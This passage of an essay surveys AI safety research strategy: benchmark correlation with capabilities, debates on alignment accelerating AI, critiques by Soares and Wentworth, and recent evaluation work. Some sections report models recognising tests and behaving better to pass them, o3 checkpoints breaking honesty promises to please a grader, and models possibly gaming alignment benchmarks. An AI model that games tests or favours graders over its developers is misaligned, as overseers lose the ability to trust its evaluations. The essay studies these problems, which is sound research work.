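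They scored 27 base models (models without further training as assistants) and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. After putting the scores on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the scores on each safety benchmark, which measures how similarly the two rank the models.

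The following results are for chat models. A higher benchmark score always means greater safety, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
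| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade answers roughly as people would, therefore behaves much like another capability test. This supports the post's warning about task preferences, and the TruthfulQA result supports its warning about truthfulness.

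ETHICS, a benchmark of moral knowledge, is more awkward for Hendrycks, who led its development. The post recommends machine ethics as a field with few externalities, but a model's ETHICS score mostly reflects how capable the model is. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish knowing about ethics from being inclined to act on it. The inclination to act is closer to what MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without checking each benchmark.

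The negative correlations are reported to decimal places, but they are less certain than that precision implies. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10% to −75%. The models tested weren't fully independent, since several came from the same families. The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests measured something distinct from general performance in earlier models but now track it.

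### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation across models doesn't show that research on a benchmark makes AI more capable. Among children, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, larger models trained on more data do better on both MMLU and ETHICS. A method that raised a fixed model's ETHICS score without changing its other abilities would have no measured externality, however high the correlation across models.

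In the fifth essay, Hendrycks and Woodside ask separately, for each research area, how much general progress would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would improve general capabilities. *Safetywashing* mainly addresses the first question. Its result for ETHICS fits the essay's prediction that more capable models would find moral decisions easier. So ETHICS may be a poor choice because ordinary progress will raise its scores anyway, which is a different objection from saying that work on it speeds up AI.

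To find out whether a method has an externality, researchers have to apply it to a model and compare the model's capabilities before and after. Results on calibration show why it helps to use the same model for both measurements. Ren and colleagues measured how two calibration metrics correlate with accuracy on MMLU. The correlation was 20.1% for root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and 95.5% for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

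The Brier score is so closely related to accuracy because it contains two terms:

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + refinement term

For a model that always states the same confidence and is right with probability *p*, the refinement term is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a worse score of 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may stay about the same.

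Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to a norm of holding the model fixed, since people have ignored similar norms before. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. But Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric, although scores on those questions have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. They prefer benchmarks that control for capabilities by design, as RMS calibration error does.

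A safety benchmark can be independent of capabilities and still be poor. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only metric was a pass/fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

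Yu and colleagues also point out that a test score is a poor guide to harm unless people know how often the tested situation arises. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests will produce about ten harmful answers per million requests if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, but only about one if 1 in 10,000 is. Similarly, a method that rises above the trend on the post's chart has made AI safer only if the vertical axis measures something connected to real danger.

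### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played such a large part in advancing AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He criticises "pragmatic alignment", his term for the approach of a circle of people who accepted consequentialist arguments for building AI or working with AI companies, and who almost never challenged anyone for misusing those arguments. He is not referring to PAIS.

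Much of Ngo's evidence concerns OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the effort to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of his reasons was that alignment research needed stronger models. Other researchers built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague defending it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, as well as techniques from InstructGPT.

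Ngo also disputes Christiano's later claim that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. He thinks OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good examples. If he is right, RLHF made the models much more useful.

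The "overhang" argument has also drawn criticism. It holds that faster progress now uses up the easy gains, making later progress slower and less dangerous. Christiano used it to defend both RLHF and early investment in language-model agents. Ngo replies that people have made the same case for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, and that speeding up all of them would leave hardly anything to slow later progress.

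Ngo's history supports Hendrycks's point about motivated reasoning, but it doesn't show how much sooner AI advanced as a result. Other people might have built similar systems at about the same time, and Ngo is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. The people who scaled up GPT-3 also cared about safety and advanced capabilities deliberately, not as an accidental side effect. Christiano had argued in 2023 that most of the acceleration came from cases like this.

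The post's tests would have shown that the two projects that led to ChatGPT also advanced general capabilities. Internet access and following clear instructions are both on the post's list of such capabilities, and looking facts up improves a model's accuracy more obviously than its honesty. Hendrycks and Woodside had also warned about training on task preferences months before ChatGPT came out. Safety could therefore be distinguished from capabilities in these cases, but such a test is of little use if the people running the projects have reasons not to apply it.

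### Capabilities that alignment research needs

By 2026 some safety researchers had proposed deliberately advancing certain capabilities. They expect AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and want those systems to be good at philosophy and other reasoning where answers are hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that handing alignment research to AIs is safer while the AIs are less capable overall, which is a reason to improve the relevant skills before others. Wei Dai suggests making AIs better at strategy so that they might help arrange a pause in AI development. All three acknowledge that advancing these capabilities could backfire.

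*Anti-Slop Interventions?* gives another reason why the two kinds of research may converge. It takes up the alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument that disaster is most likely to come from "slop" (work by AIs that looks good but isn't) rather than from AIs scheming against people. Developers who want useful products also have reason to get rid of slop. According to the essay, most research is dual-use, so researchers should keep it secret or disclose it carefully.

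A critic on LessWrong replied that weaknesses such as poor judgement and unreliability on tasks without a clear right answer hold back both alignment research and AI research in general. Techniques also spread. Telling a model to think step by step, which once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, helped inspire today's reasoning models. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for projects that smarter AI can't speed up much, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause. A model that is good at alignment research is of limited use if nobody can trust it.

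One defender of the idea compared it to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A small team could greatly improve a model's Ainu without improving its reasoning, and the same might be true of parts of philosophy that don't help with mathematics or programming. The defender added that AI companies already work so hard on general abilities that outsiders would add little. A more serious danger would be improving skills that companies neglect but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it.

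In the post, Hendrycks and Woodside say that capabilities externalities may become more acceptable if safety research can't progress without them. In their fifth essay, they recommend building AI that does moral philosophy, which they said nobody was working on in 2022. But they want researchers to use existing capabilities for this, and they warn that improving research or reflection in general would have extremely high externalities.

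Their two measurements could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could train a model on philosophical arguments and test whether it also got better at AI research. The critic said examples of narrow improvements with no wider use would be persuasive. But such a test covers only the model the researchers trained. If they publish the technique and a company adapts it to other kinds of reasoning, the acceleration will happen in models they never measured.

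## The objection that measurable problems are the wrong problems

Measuring safety and capabilities separately is useful only if the safety score reflects something that will matter in far more capable systems. Nate Soares and John Wentworth think most safety research fails this condition. Soares was running MIRI when he published his criticism, *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth tries to explain how the field went wrong. Both criticize a style of research that the post recommends, though neither names PAIS, Hendrycks or Woodside in the body of his essay.

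### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise rapidly to many fields outside its training, which he calls the sharp left turn. He thinks alignment will not generalise nearly as well, so the good behaviour developers saw in tests is likely to break down. This is what he means by a "hard bit" of alignment, and it is one reason Yudkowsky's first critical try might go badly even after years of good results.

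Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time desires for things like food and sex served that end well enough. Then people began to build up knowledge through culture, much faster than their genes could change, and invented birth control. Similarly, he expects a very capable AI to gain many of its abilities outside the training process that developers use to correct it.

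Capabilities might generalise better than goals because mistaken beliefs lead to failures that expose them. An engineer who is wrong about steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for. But an AI can't learn from how steel behaves that it has the wrong goal.

One plan Soares criticises is Truthful AI, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. As he describes it, developers train AIs to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone and how to fix it. He asks how developers would keep an AI truthful through the sharp left turn. He compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice, but he thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed even at that. Truth is harder to define, partly because the definition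 has to cover what the AI's operators believe and what counts as manipulating them. He concludes that the plan assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to help solve.

Truthful AI includes an appendix on alignment, whose main author replied that the paper had never offered truthfulness as a way around these difficulties. The appendix said that work on truthfulness would run into many of them.

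The same criticism applies to the honesty research that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. Soares also complains that people see language models learn to answer moral questions as readily as they learn to explain jokes, and conclude that alignment is easy. He doesn't mention the ETHICS benchmark, but it tests roughly that ability. His theory does not predict that today's models will struggle with such questions, and he expects little more advance evidence than people already have.

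This makes the theory hard to test. If Soares expects good results on current models, they can't count against him, and his case rests on the evolutionary analogy and general arguments about learning. One commenter disputed the analogy, arguing that evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but did not directly optimise their goals. On this view, training an AI is more like the way a person acquires values during a lifetime. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the sharp left turn unlikely. Richard Ngo put the probability that Soares is right at around 20%, which is high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem but not to justify dropping everything else.

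Soares praises the researchers he criticises and wants more of them to work on the central problem, but he doesn't ask people to drop everything else. He says he might think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas like Wentworth's, even though he expects Wentworth's to fail. The arithmetic supports this, since a hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly argue against betting a whole field on one idea, so the disagreement is mostly about which projects the field should pursue.

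### Searching where the light is

Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth explains the idea with three imaginary researchers.

Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any likely obstacle to humanity's survival. But funders can see Bob's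 output much more easily than its effect on survival.

This selection can change a field quickly, even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 50 newcomers start on tractable problems and 50 on hard ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second continue. After two years, 32 people are still working on tractable problems and 2 on hard ones.

Carol also works on ELK. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She wonders for a moment how to solve the problem without trustworthy feedback, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching, and says that she justifies it afterwards. She may say that she needs a simplifying assumption, that the easier version will still bring useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term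 AIs that can then solve the harder version.

Hendrycks and Woodside give similar reasons for studying microcosms. They also hope that good metrics will attract people who haven't considered the underlying risk. If Wentworth is right, recruiting people this way would also give the field hundreds of researchers like Bob.

He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. He says the field has too few of them because it relies on student effective altruism clubs for recruitment. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His evidence is largely his own impression of people such as those at ILIAD, a theory conference. People who attend a theory conference probably do see ways to make progress on theory, but that doesn't show that their approaches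 would work.

### Tractability and its limits

In a later LessWrong review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one user argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and that most of the essay expresses a preference for physics-style work. The reviewer added, citing a comment by Leo Gao, that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway.

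The argument from tractability depends on how important the tractable problem is. Suppose solving a hard problem would remove 20 percentage points of extinction risk, and a team has a 1% chance of solving it. Its expected contribution is 0.2 points. A team with a 50% chance of solving an easier problem worth 1 point has a larger expected contribution, 0.5 points. But if the easier problem is worth only 0.1 points, that contribution falls to 0.05, less than the first team's. Hendrycks and Mazeika's ranking of problems depends on importance in the same way. Progress on a benchmark can show that a problem is tractable, but not how much extinction risk solving it would remove.

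Wentworth's essay doesn't settle the importance question either. He says he mostly takes it as given that streetlighting has won, and refers readers to his earlier series and to Soares's essay. Soares argues mostly with imaginary versions of other researchers and says he is probably misunderstanding some of them. One ELK researcher objected that ELK's designers explicitly don't plan to ask an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know.

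The flinching explanation is also weak because, if every defence of easier work is a rationalisation, no defence can count against it. One reviewer dismissed this part as armchair psychologising, while another found it insightful. The selection argument is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. Wentworth concedes that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

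In reply to Soares's essay, Paul Christiano recommended finding and working on the hardest concrete difficulties that people currently understand, even if others will appear later. Wentworth objected that this fails automatically whenever the hard part is finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant only that researchers can give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not that they can state it formally. He didn't think anyone had yet done this for the sharp left turn. Another commenter pointed out that a researcher could search indefinitely for a faithful statement of a problem that doesn't exist.

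### Judging progress without a benchmark

Researchers who give up benchmarks need another way to recognise progress. Soares's review of Wentworth's work shows how hard this can be. Wentworth was studying "natural abstractions", the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to form many of the same concepts. If so, people might be able to find those concepts inside an AI and direct it toward the ones they choose. Soares welcomed the attempt because success would solve a large part of the problem. But he didn't believe the key hypothesis, didn't expect the project to succeed, and thought Wentworth was now spending most of his time on something else.

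Wentworth replied that Soares had this last part wrong. Wentworth was studying how learning systems come to represent abstractions, and he wanted claims he could test on many existing systems and theorems that would extend those claims to new kinds of system.

Two prominent critics of measurable research therefore agreed on the goal but disagreed about whether one of the main attempts to reach it had much chance of success. Such disagreement is ordinary in science. Researchers who use benchmarks also disagree about which methods will work, but they can find out more quickly. Wentworth's plan to test his claims on existing systems suggests that he wants this sort of feedback too.

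Ngo, whose retrospective blamed alignment researchers for speeding up AI, has defended research whose usefulness can't be shown in advance. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, so demanding a plan for impact may steer people away from the most important discoveries. This is a good argument against judging basic research by its expected applications, but a weaker one against testing it, since astronomers could check Newton's theory against the motions of the planets long before anyone used it to launch a satellite. Wei Dai replied to Ngo that scientific curiosity drove most of the progress in AI and so helped create the danger.

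### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts by working out how its work could help AGI go well. It then picks a "North Star", a problem it would need to solve along the way, such as catching an AI that is scheming against its developers. Finally, it designs a proxy task that researchers can attempt on existing models and that gives them objective feedback. A proxy task is good if success would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star.

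The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, subtracted it, and saw the rate rise to about 8%. The proxy task is suppressing awareness of tests in one model, and the North Star is being able to trust tests of later models. The perfect score was misleading, as Soares might have expected, but empirical researchers noticed the problem and partly corrected it.

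The DeepMind team also described a mistake of its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped people could understand each feature. They measured how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity, and their methods improved on this metric, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the features to be useful. When the team tried practical tasks, detectors built from these features mostly did no better than simpler ones on unfamiliar data. The features were still good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but the team decided the method had received too much investment.

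Here a metric clearly made research look tractable without showing whether it was useful. Another metric exposed the problem, which supports Hendrycks and Woodside's emphasis on measurement but also shows that having a number to improve isn't enough. Hendrycks welcomed the team's announcement and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because he had doubts about it.

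The team acknowledges that researchers can overfit to proxy tasks. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team also accepts that proxy tasks are less useful if AGI is very different from language models. But it expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones, which is close to the assumption Soares rejects.

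Its advice on time limits would probably not satisfy Wentworth either. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if it shows no promise, a test Alice would have failed. The team says a researcher can then try another approach to the same problem, and it wants some of the field to keep doing open-ended basic science. But if everyone followed the advice strictly, problems that need a year of apparently fruitless thought would get very little attention.

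### From speculation to experiment

Some dangers that once looked too speculative to measure can now be measured. One is reward-seeking, in which an AI tries to please whatever is grading it instead of doing what people intended. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because a reward-seeking AI then acts the same way as one that is doing what people intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

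They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour and *R*₂ is how often the second does, the measure of reward-seeking is:

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

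A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over another party's. The documents have to describe the two as preferring different things, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may act as if users like it too. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

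They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed its capabilities without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The values of Δ here follow from the reported rates.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
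| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, averaged over 14 evaluations, for harmless choices of programming style, but the model's preferences between users, developers and other authorities changed much less.

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for this kind of result, in which researchers quantify a theoretical distinction and track how it changes during training. But it doesn't test the sharp left turn. The trend comes from one training run of a model with no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the narrow set of situations they tested. A far more capable AI might also notice that someone had implanted its beliefs, though the experiments showed no clear sign of this.

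The paper also gives the critics some support. A competent reward-seeking model may score as well on alignment tests as one whose goals match its developers' goals. If developers penalise the reward-seeking model's bad behaviour, it may learn only what graders reward in that situation. More tests of the usual kind would then improve the scores without improving the model's goals.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

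The difficulty already affects judgements about leading models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. According to a blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the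 report.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, we can infer very little from its safety about a more capable successor. Developers therefore can't cite the absence of a catastrophe so far as strong evidence that their alignment methods work, though this doesn't show that the successor will be misaligned or that the sharp left turn is real. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is a milder form of Soares's worry.

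An argument from limited capabilities also needs good measurements of capability, and these are becoming harder to get. The blogger reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of its models' ability to do AI research have saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between strong models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

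Measurements of alignment are worse. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

Researchers who run these experiments can share the critics' worry about later systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. Researchers could test part of that worry by predicting, before each new model is ready, which alignment results will carry over to it. If these predictions repeatedly failed, that would be strong evidence for the critics, while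 repeated success would be weaker evidence against Soares, since he expects the break to come at a level of capability that those models may all fall short of.
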